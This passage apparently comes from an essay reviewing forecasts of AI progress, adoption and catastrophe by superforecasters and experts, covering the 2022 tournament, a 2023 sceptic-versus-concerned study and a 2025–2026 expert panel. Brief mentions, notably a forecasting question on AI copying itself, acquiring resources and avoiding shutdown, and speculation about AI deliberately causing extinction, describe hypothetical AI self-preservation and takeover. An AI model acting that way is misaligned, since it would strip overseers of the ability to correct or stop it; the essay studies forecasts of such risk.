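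The sceptics therefore expected AI to be highly capable for centuries before it became dominant. Some of their reasons concerned adoption. They gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost, a collective decision or something else, while the concerned group gave 4 percent. But a delay of three and a half centuries is far longer than the average adoption lag of 45 years that Comin and Hobijn estimated, so past adoption lags alone can't explain it. The sceptics also expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to still need people. Many thought AI might remain a tool, or that people would keep it under control.

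The two groups disagreed less on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being.

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent. The last row implies a 30 percent chance of disaster for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Much, but not all, of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The gap is also narrower because the question includes outcomes milder than extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02 percent among the sceptics and 12 percent in the concerned group.

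### Base rates and long chains

The report uses pseudonyms for its participants. Ash, a sceptic, argued that if a substantially new technology is going to be widely available in 2030, "the consumer market should have started already". This rule assumes that a technology takes at least about seven years to go from first sales to wide availability. It may work for household robots, which Ash had in mind, but it would have failed for chatbots. Nobody was selling anything like ChatGPT in 2018, yet nearly half of American employees were using AI at work by mid-2025.

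James, another sceptic, argued that the delays would add up. He expected it to take longer than people think to build a superhuman AI, then some time for its goals to go wrong, and then a long time for it to try to kill everyone. He said his view of the risk would be very different for the twenty-second century or later.

Concerned participants replied that base rates are little help if AI changes the world radically. Wesley, one of this group, argued that people should be wary of very confident starting points because different reference classes suggest different ones. This objection is stronger against an estimate of 0.12 percent than against using history in general. Wesley also said that one of the sceptics' best arguments was that many reference classes count strongly against explosive economic growth. Quentin, also in the concerned group, thought the sceptics' most helpful point was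 how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy.

Sceptics also multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five of each. If each thing that must go wrong has a 25 percent chance, the risk is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1 percent. If each thing that must go right has a 95 percent chance, the probability of survival is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent, which leaves a risk of about 23 percent. These invented figures give results close to the two groups' original medians, although none of the individual steps looks extreme. The assumption of slow change matters here because slow change would give people more time to interrupt a chain of failures.

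Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most progress in AI's abilities mattered even less. The answers to the questions about AI writing code and solving new maths problems would, if anything, push a typical pair slightly further apart.

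### The 2022 tournament

The 2023 project followed a larger tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, including those for four questions on AI. Three were about scores on standard tests (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for knowledge of many subjects and QuALITY for reading long passages), and the fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

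| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives something a 9 percent chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, but four such results are harder to excuse. These four clearly weren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them, so they are probably closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they always happened together or not at all, it would be no lower than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the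 experts.

The same forecasters expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. Of all the results, these two come closest to testing how fast a technology spreads, and someone who had assumed slow change would have done better on both.

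Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters did not beat the rule of predicting no change or the rule of extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

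Assuming that things change slowly is easy to confuse with assuming that they continue at their present rate, because the two usually give similar forecasts. The forecasts differ greatly when a quantity is already rising fast. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts of spending on AI training from the XPT, a forecasting tournament, with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Superforecasters in the tournament expected growth of 6.4 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch used 34 to 91 percent. At 11 percent, spending doubles in a little under seven years, while at 34 percent it takes less than two and a half. These growth rates are assumptions rather than results, but they show that careful people can disagree widely about a number that affects almost everything else in a forecast.

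The tournament gives little reason to trust one side more on catastrophe. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy on the scored questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of long-term risks. The experts did better on questions about AI benchmarks but worse on those about hydrogen and carbon removal.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. Panel members spend far less time on each forecast than participants in the 2023 project did. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

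In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a substantial underestimate. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still wrong by about five years, but a test this small is weak evidence of how much better the new model was.

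The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, in a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task AI could complete by this measure was one that took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was just short of the forecast, with more than seven months to go.

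The same survey asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at this level of reliability. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the older and slower of the two rates for METR's main measure, AI would get there in about 17 months, in the autumn of 2027. The experts were therefore expecting progress to slow considerably. They may be right, but the 2022 results don't support forecasts that a trend will break.

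Panel members have slightly raised their estimates of AI's importance. In 2025 and again nine months later, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel still doesn't expect artificial general intelligence soon. Experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it exists, and their median year, if that happens, was 2050. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a professional in the top 10 percent at 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

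The wording of the questions has also caused problems. The panel has to imagine slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025), a critique of the first report, argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to general intelligence. The survey also asked what share of panel members would eventually choose each scenario. Someone certain that opinion would split 70 to 30 between slow and rapid progress would answer 30 percent for rapid, even if they didn't believe rapid progress had a 30 percent chance. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

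People who expect fast change have less of a track record, because much of what they predict, including the central events of AI 2027, isn't due yet. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its estimates had become slightly shorter. Its model forecasts, among other things, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The accuracy of such forecasts can be judged only when the events happen or the predicted dates pass without them, so the revision doesn't add to the record.

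### Forecasts of adoption, jobs and harm

Nearly all AI forecasts with known results concern how well AI performs on tests. Those results count against people who expected AI's abilities to improve slowly. But someone who badly underestimated AI's score on a maths test can still be right that hospitals will take 20 years to reorganise around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this second kind of claim, that organisations will be slow to adopt AI.

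Economists seem to separate AI progress from faster economic growth. In a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, 61 percent of the economists surveyed expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The median forecast for annual economic growth was still 2.5 percent, close to the historical trend.

The expert panel has forecast how intensively people will use AI, but no scores for these forecasts seem to have been published. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a page on a prediction market, gives the panel's estimates as 4 percent of US work hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. If the share followed a logistic curve towards 100 percent, going from 4 to 18 percent in five years would imply a growth rate k of about 0.33 a year, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take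 about 13 years. That is slower than the spread of AI among American employees, as one would expect of a measure of intensity.

On jobs, the panel predicted what share of hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The share was 15 percent in 2019 and 2023, and has since fallen to 7 percent. The median expert expects it to stay near that level until 2040. Even an accurate forecast of this share wouldn't show that AI was responsible for it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes the evidence so far as mixed. Danish researchers found a fall in early-career employment like the one in Brynjolfsson's American data, but it was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI.

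In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying each median by that one in four chance gives an overall chance of roughly 16 to 18 percent by 2031, less than a decade after ChatGPT's release.

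These forecasters evidently don't treat the speed of past change as a limit. They most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which don't require AI to be widely used. The threshold is also far below the catastrophes that the two groups disagreed about in 2023, so a superforecaster could consistently give this event a 70 percent chance and those catastrophes a tiny fraction of 1 percent.

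The median expert estimated a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

The panel's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25 percent chance by 2028. The American government came close to doing so on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released the models, so the order didn't count, although forecasters who expected governments to act soon were broadly right.

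The FBI's cybercrime figures for 2026 will be an early test of the harm forecasts. Reported losses roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. By 2031, those forecasts rise to $46 billion and $70 billion. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would pass $80 billion by 2031, so even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth over the period than in recent years. Most of these losses may be unrelated to AI, and the FBI's total won't separate out the losses that are related.
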